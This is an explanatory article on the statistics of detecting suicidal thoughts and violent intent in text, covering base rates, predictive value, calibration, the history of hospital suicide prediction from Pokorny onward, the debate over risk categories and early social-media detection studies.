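# Detecting suicidal thoughts and violent intent in text that does not ask for help

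## How risk detection in text works, and the arithmetic of rare events

Risk detection in text means searching what people write for signs that they may attempt suicide or attack someone. Clinicians and teachers have always done some of this by reading. Software now does much more of it, on school accounts, social media posts, hospital records and conversations with AI chatbots. Many of the people whose writing it scans have not asked for help, and nearly all are in no danger. Because the words are often ambiguous and the events are rare, detection is much harder than one would expect from a published accuracy score.

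A novelist trying out a character's voice could write "I wanted to go to sleep and never wake up" in a diary. So could a widow describing the week after the funeral, or someone looking back, perhaps with relief, on a crisis they came through ten years ago. The words alone don't distinguish these writers from someone who felt this way last night and may feel it again tonight.

Many people have reason to write about suicide without being in current danger, because they know someone who died by suicide or had suicidal thoughts in the past. *Suicidal Thoughts and Knowing Someone Who Died by Suicide Among Adults*, which uses a US government survey from late 2023, reports that 42.4 percent of adults personally know someone who died by suicide. In *Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts among adults in Germany*, about 18 percent of adults reported suicidal thoughts at some time in their lives and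 about 6 percent in the past year, so about two in three of those who had ever had such thoughts had not had them for at least a year.

Even the people who mean the sentence literally, about the present, are a large group. In *Assessment of Latent Subgroups With Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior*, Bryan, Bryan and colleagues (2022) asked 9,153 US adults a question in almost the same words, and 10.1 percent said that within the past year they had wished, for more than a few minutes, to go to sleep and never wake up. Only 3.2 percent reported a suicide attempt in that year, and even that rate, from an online sample, is probably too high, since the main federal survey finds a rate below 1 percent. When the researchers grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, one cluster of 30 gun owners had an estimated 63 percent probability of a recent attempt and a zero probability of the wish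 never to wake up. A detector built around the diary sentence would have missed that whole cluster, although 30 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Who the text is for

People who message a crisis line have already decided that something is wrong. The base rate, which is the share of people screened who actually have the condition, is therefore high. The counsellor can also ask them whether they mean to act tonight.

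A diary has neither advantage. Its author has no reader in mind, explains nothing, and may write mostly when they feel bad. A message to a friend relies on shared history, so "kill me now" about a Monday meeting means whatever the two of them usually mean by it. A chatbot can ask a follow-up question, but the person typing may have wanted a poem, help with an essay, or just somewhere to put the thought. A chapter of a novel or a dictated note may not be addressed to anyone.

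*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit suicidal ideation ("I want to kill myself") from implicit ideation, which people convey through metaphor, sarcasm or distorted thinking ("The world would be better off without me"). Suicidal ideation here covers thinking about, considering or planning suicide. Implicit risk is a somewhat wider idea that covers danger suggested by tone, metaphor, theme or change over time, with no direct statement of intent. The diary sentence is a borderline case because it more or less states a wish to be dead but no intention to act on it. A detector may do well on explicit statements and badly on implicit ones, so the paper proposes measuring the gap in performance between the two. A single overall score can hide that gap if most test cases are explicit.

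### What counts as a true case

To build most detectors, developers collect texts, label each one, and fit a model that turns the words of a new text into a score, usually between 0 and 1. They then choose a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, the model estimates the probability that *y* = 1 for a text *x*, where 1 stands for suicidal ideation and 0 for everything else.

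What the model learns then depends on what the 1 records. Often it records that an annotator read the post and thought it sounded suicidal. A model that reproduces such labels perfectly has learned to agree with annotators, who find the diary sentence as hard to judge as anyone else does because they can't contact the writer.

Self-reported ideation is a different target, because it comes from asking the person. Bryan and colleagues note that many people who attempt suicide deny having had suicidal thoughts beforehand, in some cases because the wording of the questions does not match what they experienced. Suicide attempts and suicide deaths are also separate targets. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, treated expressed ideation like a medical test for later suicide, with its own sensitivity and predictive value, which makes sense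 only because ideation and suicide are different targets.

Published work nevertheless groups different outcomes together as "suicide prediction". For *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) read 240 papers in full and excluded 98 because the outcome was neither suicide nor hospital-treated self-harm.

The distinction between thought and act also applies to violence. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of the Violent Ideations Scale questionnaire, defines violent ideation as thoughts, fantasies or daydreams of harming other people, and distinguishes it from threats and plans. It cites an early survey in which 68 percent of US undergraduates reported ever having at least one homicidal thought. A system that accurately flagged everyone who had ever had such a thought would flag most of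 those students.

### From thought to act

Current figures on suicide in the United States come from two sources. SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, surveys more than 60,000 people each year. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) counts deaths from death certificates.

| Target | Share of group | Number of people | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
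| Serious thoughts of suicide, ages 12–17 | 10.3% | 2.6 million | past year, 2025 survey |
| Suicide plan, ages 12–17 | 5.1% | 1.3 million | past year, 2025 survey |
| Suicide attempt, ages 12–17 | 2.9% | 738,000 | past year, 2025 survey |
| Serious thoughts of suicide, adults | 5.3% | 13.9 million | past year, 2025 survey |
| Suicide plan, adults | 1.8% | 4.9 million | past year, 2025 survey |
| Suicide attempt, adults | 0.9% | 2.3 million | past year, 2025 survey |
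| Death by suicide, all ages | about 0.014% | 48,789 | calendar year 2025, provisional |

The count of deaths may still rise a little. By September 2026, the health policy organisation KFF had reported nearly 250 more suicide deaths for 2025 than the final 2024 figure of 48,824 (*Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025*, 2026). The proportions are nearly the same with either count. For every death, roughly 285 adults had serious thoughts of suicide in the same year and 47 attempted it.

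The period a base rate covers matters as much as the percentage. An annual rate of 0.9 percent, spread evenly over the year, comes to less than 0.02 percent a week. The weekly rate applies to a school or platform that reads this week's writing in the hope of preventing an attempt next week.

Figures for violence are patchier. *By the Numbers 1 June 2026* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2026) reports a survey of 7,034 US adults in which 3.3 percent had seriously thought about shooting another person in the past twelve months, and 7.3 percent at some time in their lives. Gavin's *Thoughts don't kill people, but study suggests options*, an account from the university that ran the survey, adds that 21 percent of those with such thoughts had told another person, and 8 percent had taken a firearm to a particular place with a possible shooting in mind. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes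 in the Nation, 2025* (2026) gives 327.6 violent crimes and 4.1 murders per 100,000 inhabitants. These figures are only loosely comparable with the survey, because the FBI counts offences, one offender can commit several, and most violent crimes are assaults and robberies that involve no shooting. Even so, adults who had seriously thought about shooting someone in the past year outnumber a year's murders by several hundred to one.

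*Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* reports a survey that asked 5,726 Chinese secondary school students about each step from murderous thoughts to attempts. Of these students, 9.9 percent reported murderous thoughts, 2.8 percent plans, 1.3 percent preparations and 0.6 percent attempts. These are the students' own answers, and nobody checked them against police records. Much as in the suicide figures, each further step towards an act was reported by half as many students or fewer.

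### One detector and 100,000 writers

Suppose a detector reads the private writing of 100,000 people, of whom 500, or 0.5 percent, are in real danger. Spittal and colleagues use the same percentage for patients who die by suicide in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, so it is a high assumption for the general public if the detector is meant to predict death.

The detector flags 80 percent of true cases, or 400 of the 500, and misses the other 100. This percentage is its sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged, is 95 percent. The false-positive rate is therefore 5 percent, so the detector wrongly flags 4,975 of the 99,500 harmless writers.

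So the detector raises 5,375 flags, of which 400, or about 7 percent, are correct. This percentage is called the positive predictive value, or precision in machine-learning papers. The other flags, more than nine in ten, are for people like the novelist and the widow.

The general formula follows from the same counting. Write *p* for the base rate. Danger and a flag occur together in a share *p* × sensitivity of the population. Safety and a flag occur together in a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity). The positive predictive value is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

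$$\text{PPV} = \frac{p \times \text{sensitivity}}{p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity})}$$

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.80}{0.005 \times 0.80 + 0.995 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.004}{0.05375} \approx 0.074$$

This is Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence. It is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The odds are 500 to 99,500, or 1 to 199, before the flag and 16 to 199 after it, which is again a probability of about 7 percent.

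A likelihood ratio of 16 is strong compared with the 6.5 to 9.9 that Spittal and colleagues found when they pooled models built on patients' records. It is still far too low to make a flag reliable when the outcome is rare. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) shows that when the base rate is 1 percent, raising the probability to 10, 25 or 50 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99. When the base rate is 0.5 percent, a flag has an even chance of being right only if the ratio is 199. At 80 percent sensitivity, that requires a specificity of about 99.6 percent.

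Finding all 500 true cases would raise the detector's positive predictive value only to about 9 percent, because the 4,975 false flags would remain. Increasing specificity to 99 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise that value to about 29 percent. In practice, a stricter threshold that increases specificity also lowers sensitivity, because it removes true flags along with false ones.

Overall accuracy hides all of this. The detector classifies 94.9 percent of the 100,000 writers correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99.5 percent.

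The positive predictive value also depends on which outcome the detector is meant to identify. With the same sensitivity and specificity and the base rates for US adults, it is about 47 percent for serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, 13 percent for an attempt and 0.2 percent for a death. Assuming equal accuracy for all three overstates the value for deaths, because a death is surely harder to predict from text than suicidal thoughts are to detect. A vendor's report that half of all flags are correct may be true of suicidal thoughts, but a parent or head teacher takes it as a claim about deaths.

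A flag that means a 7 percent risk is informative, because that risk is about fifteen times the average. Fanshawe and Fazel argue that raising a risk estimate from 1 percent to between 5 and 10 percent can be useful to a clinician, who can treat whatever is driving the risk or draw up a safety plan with the patient, with little downside. They also insist that such a tool should support a clinical assessment and never make the decision on its own. A platform or school that scans private writing usually has no clinical assessment to consider alongside the flag.

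The system also creates a false-positive burden, which is the total work, intrusion and harm caused by flags on harmless people. Reading all 5,375 flags at five minutes each would take about 450 hours. A stranger would read the private writing of nearly five thousand people because of misflagging, which means treating a harmless person or text as dangerous. If the system reads new entries every week, it could misflag the same person 52 times a year. A novelist working on a bleak book, for example, may keep writing passages that trigger flags.

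### Good rankings, wrong probabilities

Researchers often use datasets in which half the texts are true cases, because this gives a detector plenty of cases to learn from. On 100,000 such texts, the same detector flags 40,000 of the 50,000 true cases and 2,500 of the 50,000 harmless texts. Its positive predictive value is 40,000 / 42,500, or about 94 percent. Its sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratio are the same as before, and only the share of true cases has changed.

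The effect appears in real studies. Among the papers that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, Edgcomb's 2023 study of 600 children in emergency departments, 47.3 percent of whom were cases of self-harm, has a positive predictive value of 90.3 percent. Coley's 2021 study of 530,639 psychiatric outpatients, 0.7 percent of whom were cases, has a positive predictive value of 4.0 percent. Edgcomb's value is more than twenty times higher, but the model's likelihood ratio is only somewhat better, at 10.4 compared with 6.2. At a base rate of 0.5 percent, the positive predictive value of Edgcomb's model would be about 5 percent.

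Many papers sidestep the problem by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it measures only how well a model ranks people.

A model can rank patients by risk reasonably well and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* (Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on the hospital records of patients with multiple sclerosis to predict suicidal behaviour over years of follow-up. It reached an AUC of 0.77. The half of the sample kept for testing had about 7,560 patients, 52 of them true cases. With the threshold set at 95 percent specificity, the model found 12 of the 52 and flagged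 375 other patients. At 80 percent specificity, it found 33 and flagged 1,502 others. To find 47, it had to flag 3,914 patients who showed no suicidal behaviour, more than half of everyone in the test. The positive predictive value was about 3 percent or lower at all five reported thresholds.

Their model adds up points for each diagnosis, drug and laboratory result. The total ranks patients but is not a probability. Other models output a number that looks like a probability, so their calibration matters. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among cases that a calibrated model scores at 5 percent, about 5 percent prove true.

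A model can rank writers well and still fail this badly. Suppose a model learned from the half-and-half sample and is calibrated there. It gives a text a score of 94 percent, or odds of about 16 to 1. Among the 100,000 ordinary writers, the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 16 to 199, a probability of about 7 percent. Similarly, a score of 99 percent should be 33 percent, and a score of 50 percent should be 0.5 percent. This correction changes the scores but not the order of the writers, so the AUC stays the same and can't show that the original probabilities were wrong.

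Rescaling of this kind is simple when the base rate is known, but it assumes that the dangerous and harmless texts in the training sample resemble those the system will process. If the harmless texts were all chat about football, the model has not been trained to distinguish a grieving widow from a person in danger, and rescaling its scores cannot correct that. Calibration is also no use unless the scores rank writers by risk. A program that gave all 100,000 writers a score of 0.5 percent would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to identify which writers were in danger.

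When an outcome is rare, calibration is hard even to check. Among 100 people scored at 5 percent, a calibrated model should see about five true cases, but two or nine would not be surprising. Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that even detecting a doubling of risk takes a sample of more than 5,000 people when the outcome affects 1 percent of those without the risk factor and half the population has the factor. If one person in ten has the factor, it takes more than 14,000. Barak-Corren and colleagues had thousands of patients to test on, but only 52 cases, which would be about five per band if divided among ten bands of predicted risk.

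## Predicting suicide from patients' records, 1954 to 2025

Psychiatric hospitals faced the base-rate problem long before anyone scanned diaries or posts, and under better conditions. Suicide is far more common among their patients than among the public, staff can question patients directly, and researchers can check predictions against death records years later. If prediction fails in hospitals, it is unlikely to succeed on a stranger's diary.

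Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate a limit on predicting any infrequent event. His argument, quoted in *The Role of Big Data Analytics in Predicting Suicide* (Kessler, Bernecker and colleagues, 2019), is that a hospital that sets its cutoff low enough to catch most future suicides also catches a "prodigious number of false positives", far too many patients to treat as suicidal, but if it treats only the patients with the highest scores, it misses most of those who will die. Murphy (1972) replied that whether prediction is practical depends on what the hospital plans to do for the patients it identifies. No hospital could put thousands of people on a locked ward, but it might well be able to phone them. The two sides still disagree over roughly this point.

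### Pokorny's veterans

Alex Pokorny tried to predict which of 4,800 men newly admitted to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston would die by suicide. For *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), he rated them on most of the measures that earlier work had linked to suicide, then based his predictions on single items, combined scores and statistical functions. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) gives the five-year results for the 803 men he classed as high-risk and for everyone else.

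| Pokorny's classification | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |

A high-risk man was four times as likely to die by suicide as a lower-risk man, but more of the deaths occurred in the lower-risk group because it was five times larger. The calculated sensitivity is 45 percent, the specificity 84 percent and the likelihood ratio 2.7. Pokorny wrote that he might tolerate missing half the deaths. But he objected that 96.3 percent of the high-risk men did not die by suicide, and concluded that "the application of such a test is simply not feasible".

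Loosening the criteria doesn't help much. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Final Recommendation Statement* describes another scoring system, apparently for the same 4,800 patients, that flagged 35 of the 63 who died by suicide and 1,206 who did not, so fewer than 3 percent of its flags were correct.

Pokorny also calculated how an almost perfect test would perform. He assumed a suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 and a test with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, as Carter and Spittal (2018) recount in *Suicide Risk Assessment*. Among 100,000 patients, the test would flag 495 of the 500 who die by suicide and 995 of the rest, so only 33 percent of its flags would be correct. Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, give the same 33 percent for a rate of 50 per 100,000, which must be a mistake because the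 figure at that rate is below 5 percent.

### Bigger datasets and machine learning

Hospitals and armies now hold far more data than Pokorny could collect by hand. Nielssen and colleagues describe a US Army study that used detailed personnel records and machine learning to predict suicide in the year after 53,769 discharges from psychiatric hospital. The 5 percent with the highest predicted risk, 2,689 cases, had a suicide rate 22 times that of the rest, compared with a factor of four in Pokorny's study. Yet only 1.3 percent of the Army's high-risk group died by suicide, compared with 3.7 percent of Pokorny's. The Army study followed people for one year rather than five, and a little over one in a thousand of the whole group died by suicide in that time. Nearly half of the deaths were again in the lower-risk group.

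Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, pooled 102 models covering 20 million people and 106,902 suicides. The pooled sensitivity was 44 percent and the specificity 84 percent, each within one percentage point of Pokorny's result. In the 36 cohort studies, which follow a whole group forward in time, the positive predictive value was 2.8 percent. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because developers tested these exploratory models on the same data they had used to build them.

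Machine-learning models did somewhat better than clinical judgement, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their pooled odds ratio, which compares the odds of suicide in the high-risk and lower-risk groups, was 11.6, against 4.7 for clinicians, and both estimates were uncertain. Machine-learning models used 26 risk factors on average, and the other statistical models used 6.5. Among those other models, the ones with more factors performed no better than the ones with fewer.

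The review by Spittal and colleagues is narrower, covering only machine learning, and includes 53 studies with 35 million records. In cohort studies of suicide, the pooled sensitivity was 45 percent at 95 percent specificity. The likelihood ratio was 9.9, with a wide plausible range of 3.8 to 21.9. That is higher than Pokorny's 2.7, but Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and they conclude that the algorithms are no more accurate than older risk scales.

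Study design also makes a large difference. For self-harm, sensitivity was 82 percent in case-control studies, where researchers assemble the cases and the comparison group separately, but 46 percent in cohort studies. The cohort figure is the better guide to what a hospital would get, because a hospital has to apply the model to every patient.

Spittal and colleagues then calculated what a given likelihood ratio would mean in six populations. The table reproduces some of their results. Each percentage in the last four columns is the share of flagged people who would have the outcome within a year.

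| Outcome and population | Base rate, one year | Ratio 6 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital-treated self-harm | 2.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
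| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 29.4% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment | 16% | 53.3% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

At a likelihood ratio of 6, fewer than one in a thousand flags for suicide in the general population are correct, compared with more than half of flags for repeat self-harm.

These are annual figures, but a clinician deciding whether to send someone home wants to know the risk tonight or this week. *Suicide risk assessment: clinical implications of the unpredictability of suicidal behavior* (2026) models the effect of shortening the prediction period for patients who have just left psychiatric hospital. Over a year there are about 77 false positives for each correct prediction of suicide, and over a single day there are at least 4,600. The calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same as the period shortens. A test that detected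 an immediate crisis unusually well would produce fewer false positives, but it would need to produce far fewer to be useful.

### The case for abandoning risk categories

Carter and Spittal, Nielssen and colleagues, and several professional bodies argue that hospitals should stop sorting patients into high and low risk to decide who gets which treatment. One of their objections is that most people in the high-risk group will never attempt suicide, so any coercive treatment, such as detention in hospital, falls mainly on people who did not need it. Nielssen and colleagues hold that assessed risk alone is never enough to justify detention.

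The low-risk label may do more harm, because it can reassure staff about the group in which most deaths occur. In Pokorny's study, the lower-risk men died by suicide at a rate of about 185 per 100,000 a year, more than ten times the current US rate. Nielssen and colleagues argue that any treatment for the high-risk group has to be benign, since nearly everyone who receives it is a false positive. But if a treatment is benign and works, they say, a hospital has little reason to withhold it from lower-risk patients, who are also in much more danger than the public.

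Suicidal thoughts, the sign that most text detectors look for, have the same weakness. Across the 71 studies that McHugh and colleagues combined, 127,116 people had expressed suicidal ideation, and 2,082 of them died by suicide. Another 3,729 people died by suicide without having expressed it in their assessment. Even a program that recognised every statement of suicidal thoughts in those patients' files would have missed nearly two-thirds of the deaths, although a few very large studies dominate these raw totals.

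Carter and Spittal also explain why experienced clinicians may think they predict better than they do. Of 1,000 patients treated in hospital for self-harm, about 17 die by suicide within a year. A clinician who sends most of them home as low-risk will be correct in about 98 percent of those cases, even without any skill at prediction. When researchers measured clinicians' predictions of repeat self-harm, the likelihood ratio was only 1.67.

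Official guidance mostly follows the critics. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised against using risk categories to allocate care after self-harm in its 2022 guidelines, and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists gives the same advice. Both bodies want a mental health professional to talk with each patient about what led to the episode, what the patient needs, and which problems can be changed, such as drinking, a relationship breakdown or access to the means of suicide. Spittal and colleagues point out that several treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy, reduce repeat self-harm without patients first being sorted by risk. They also compared the algorithms with 12 standard principles for a medical screening programme and found that the algorithms fully met one and partly met another.

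American guidance is split. The US Preventive Services Task Force has not endorsed suicide-risk screening in primary care. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. According to Kessler and colleagues, many hospitals still use structured risk tools even where guidelines advise against them.

### The reply: what will the flag lead to?

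Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, accept that most published models are poor and that the positive predictive value for suicide will always be low, but argue that this does not settle whether a model is useful. They think researchers should provide an estimated probability for each patient, and clinicians should decide what to do at a given probability by weighing the drawbacks of the response against what it can achieve. Fazel helped to develop two of the tools under discussion, and Carter chaired the working group for the Australian and New Zealand guideline, so each side has some stake in the answer.

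The argument comes down to a short calculation. Let *r* be a patient's probability of a suicide attempt. Write *C*<sub>FP</sub> for the cost of responding to someone who would not have made an attempt, and *C*<sub>FN</sub> for the cost of failing to respond to someone who does. Responding risks an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Doing nothing risks *r* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Responding is better when the first quantity is smaller than the second, which gives the action threshold:

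$$r > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold is 1 percent if a missed case is 99 times as harmful as a needless response, and 20 percent if it is four times as harmful. The harm of a miss includes only what the response would have prevented, so an ineffective treatment has a high threshold however terrible the outcome. Forced admission also has a high threshold, because it seriously harms people who did not need it. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that the threshold can vary between patients, and that a clinician might reasonably set a higher one for admitting somebody with strong support at home.

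Carter and Spittal cite a rule of thumb that a prediction should have a positive predictive value above 80 percent before it determines treatment, though they allow less for cheap, safe and effective treatments. Under the formula, a threshold of 80 percent implies that treating one person needlessly is four times as bad as missing one case. Few people would accept that ratio if the intervention were a phone call. Pokorny's high-risk group had about 26 false positives for each death, which would justify intervening if missing a case were more than about 26 times as bad as intervening needlessly.

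Seyedsalehi and Fazel report an economic simulation of two responses in primary care in the United States. One was safety planning, in which the patient and a clinician agree on steps for getting through a crisis, combined with follow-up phone calls. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy. With specificity fixed at 95 percent, the simulation estimated the minimum predictive accuracy at which each would be worth its cost. Spittal and colleagues give the corresponding sensitivities.

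| Response | Minimum positive predictive value, attempts | Minimum positive predictive value, deaths | Minimum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety planning and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% | 17% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% | 36% |

These thresholds are very low. The pooled cohort models in the review by Spittal and colleagues meet both, with a sensitivity of 45 percent at the same specificity. In the general population, a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a positive predictive value of 0.10 percent for suicide. Spittal and colleagues treat that figure as hopeless, but by the simulation's standard it would justify the phone calls, though not the therapy.

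Spittal and colleagues answer that a cost-effective model can still miss most of the people who need help, because at a sensitivity below 50 percent more than half of the cases fall below the cutoff. The simulation's own thresholds support this argument, at least in psychiatric care. About 0.5 percent of patients die by suicide in the year after psychiatric discharge, seven times the minimum for safety planning and phone calls. Even Pokorny's lower-risk men, at about 0.19 percent a year, were above that minimum. The thresholds come from primary care and may not transfer exactly, but the margin is wide. If safety planning and phone calls are that cheap and safe, a psychiatric service should offer them to everybody, as Nielssen and colleagues propose. A model is more useful where the base rate is below the threshold, as in the general public, or where a treatment is too scarce to give to everybody.

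A company or school that screens diaries or messages intrudes on everyone whose writing it reads, including people it never flags. The formula leaves out this intrusion because it counts only errors. The simulation did not need to include it, since primary care patients have come to the clinic, which already holds their records.

### Who the false positives are

Some of the people a model wrongly flags are in another kind of trouble. Kessler and colleagues cite studies in which up to a third of high-risk patients who did not die by suicide later had related outcomes, including non-fatal attempts, deaths recorded as accidents and psychiatric admissions. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* compared Norwegian adolescents whom a model had wrongly flagged with those it had correctly left unflagged. The wrongly flagged group was three to seven times as likely to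 report a first suicide attempt later, depending on how strict the cutoff was. Most of them still reported no attempt, but offering help to the whole group would have reached some who did.

Kessler and colleagues also question the comparison that critics draw, arguing that with a positive predictive value of 0.4 percent, a hospital must weigh the burden on about 250 patients against saving one life, and that the burden is not obviously greater. This overstates the benefit of prediction, because a hospital can identify a patient who will die and still fail to prevent the death. If treatment prevented one death in five, the hospital would be weighing the burden on about 1,250 patients against saving one life. But Kessler and colleagues are right that clinicians, the usual alternative, also have a weak record. In one emergency-department study, clinicians' predictions of who would attempt suicide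 within six months were no better than chance.

They suggest using the tool instead to find patients whose risk is so low that they can skip a long clinical evaluation. Such a tool would need a sensitivity close to 100 percent. The multiple sclerosis model from Barak-Corren and colleagues suggests how hard this is to achieve. At its loosest reported setting, it left 3,599 patients unflagged, nearly half the total. Five of them later showed suicidal behaviour, a rate of 0.14 percent, which is a fifth of the average for the whole group. But there were only 52 cases in total, so the model missed about 10 percent of them, and a hospital that had cleared those patients might have to explain the decision to their families.

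### Calibration in practice

An action threshold of 1 percent is useful only if patients whom the model scores at 1 percent have about that risk. If their true risk is 0.3 percent, the hospital treats many people it meant to leave alone. To check, researchers apply the model to patients whose records were not used to build it, group them by predicted risk, and plot the average prediction in each group against the share who had the outcome. They also fit a line through the results. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low ones understated. The intercept shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.

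Seyedsalehi and Fazel criticize studies of suicide prediction for almost entirely neglecting to check calibration. Many older scales sort patients into groups without giving any probability, so nobody can check their calibration. They offer OxSATS as a counterexample. This calculator, developed from Swedish records of more than 37,000 people, uses 11 items to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after a person goes to hospital for self-harm. It ranked patients about as well as other models do, scoring 0.77 on a scale equivalent to the AUC, and its probabilities agreed reasonably well with outcomes for patients outside the development sample. An economic model of care in England estimated that OxMIS, a related tool for people with severe mental illness, would save money and slightly improve health at a threshold of 1 percent.

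Neither result shows that a tool prevents deaths. That would take a trial in which some clinics use the tool and others do not, and as of 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such trial for any suicide prediction model.

Kitchen and colleagues used records of 1.65 million people in Maryland, 1,944 of whom had died by suicide, to test how the proportion of suicides in the training data affects a model's performance. They trained models on samples that ranged from half suicides to the full population, then tested each one on data with the full population's proportion of suicides. The AUC hardly changed, but training on the full population raised precision, averaged across all cutoffs, from 0.045 to 0.246 in the hospital data. For patients under 18 it was only 0.036. Suicides made up about one in 436 people in the hospital data, while roughly one in 7,000 Americans dies by suicide each year,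 so precision would be lower still among the general public.

### Two problems that low prevalence causes

Fanshawe and Fazel distinguish two problems that both sides of this dispute tend to treat as one. Rare outcomes make a model hard to build, and they also make a well-built model look bad.

Suicide prediction models are difficult to build because there are few cases to learn from. A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten outcome events per risk factor examined, because with fewer the model starts to fit chance patterns in the sample. Fanshawe and Fazel cite one study that examined 2,978 risk factors with 222 events, and another that examined 272 factors with 33 suicides. Even a very large cohort may include few suicides. *Identifying long-term and imminent suicide predictors in a general population* (Balbuena, Baetz and colleagues, 2022) reports 319 among some 173,000 Norwegians followed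 for an average of 17 years. The study's machine-learning models ranked women no better than chance and men slightly worse. In a second sample, of hospital patients in Saskatoon, Canada, the positive predictive value was close to zero in every six-month period.

More data can ease that shortage but cannot remove the second difficulty, which is the strength of prediction that a rare outcome demands. Fanshawe and Fazel express it as a relative risk, the risk among flagged people divided by the risk among everyone else. With base rate *p* and sensitivity *S*,

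$$\text{RR} = \frac{\text{PPV} - pS}{p(1-S)}$$

Suppose that 1 percent of a population has the outcome and the model finds 45 percent of the cases. Flagged people must then be about 17 times as likely as the others to have the outcome for 10 percent of the flags to be correct, and 90 times as likely for half to be correct. In the Army model, which had one of the richest datasets anyone has used for this purpose, they were 22 times as likely. Relative risks of 90 are almost unknown in epidemiology, so a critic who demands that most flags be correct is asking for what medicine rarely achieves for any condition.

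Fanshawe and Fazel consider predicting a more common outcome instead, such as self-harm or suicidal thoughts, but doubt that clinicians would change a patient's care because of such a prediction. They also note that routine records cover diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions for very large numbers of people, but seldom the day-to-day changes in mood and behaviour that may come before an attempt. People sometimes write about those changes, often in places where no clinician will see them.

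## Detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts

*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which over two-thirds of people who died by suicide had no contact with professional mental health care in the year before their death. Some people who avoid clinics post on social media, where researchers can follow what they write for months.

But social media posts come without the diagnoses, prescriptions and death records that made the hospital studies possible. Researchers have to decide which posts to collect, whose posts to compare them with, who will label them, and how to train and test the model. Each decision affects the reported accuracy, and some of the highest scores in the field are due in large part to how researchers built the dataset.

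### Starting with a questionnaire

An early study, *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (Braithwaite et al., 2016), began by recruiting Twitter users through Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and offering them 30 to 50 cents for a ten-minute survey. Of 600 candidates, 135 remained after the researchers removed probable bots, inattentive respondents, duplicates and unusable accounts. Seventeen of the 135 scored above the clinical cutoff on a four-question scale of suicidal symptoms.

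A program then calculated what percentage of the words in each person's latest 200 tweets fell into categories such as anger, family and religion. The researchers used these percentages to build a decision tree, a model that classifies people using a series of yes-or-no questions. They built it using data from 134 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until everyone had been the test case once.

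The decision tree they published, fitted to the whole sample, does not use words about death or suicide. It first classifies people as not suicidal if more than 1.46 percent of their words concern achievement. This applied to 73 people, 72 of whom were not suicidal. It then uses words about religion, which classified another 40 people as not suicidal, four of them wrongly. The remaining 22 included 12 of the 17 suicidal people, and words for motion, space and time separated most of those 12 from the other 10. The result is intriguing, but a search of 88 word categories for differences between 17 people and 118 others will find some that are due to chance.

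In the leave-one-out test the tree flagged 12 people, 9 of them correctly, so its positive predictive value was 75 percent. It missed the other 8 suicidal people, so its sensitivity was 53 percent. Its specificity was 97 percent. The paper emphasises an accuracy of 92 percent, although labelling everyone "not suicidal" would have been 87 percent accurate.

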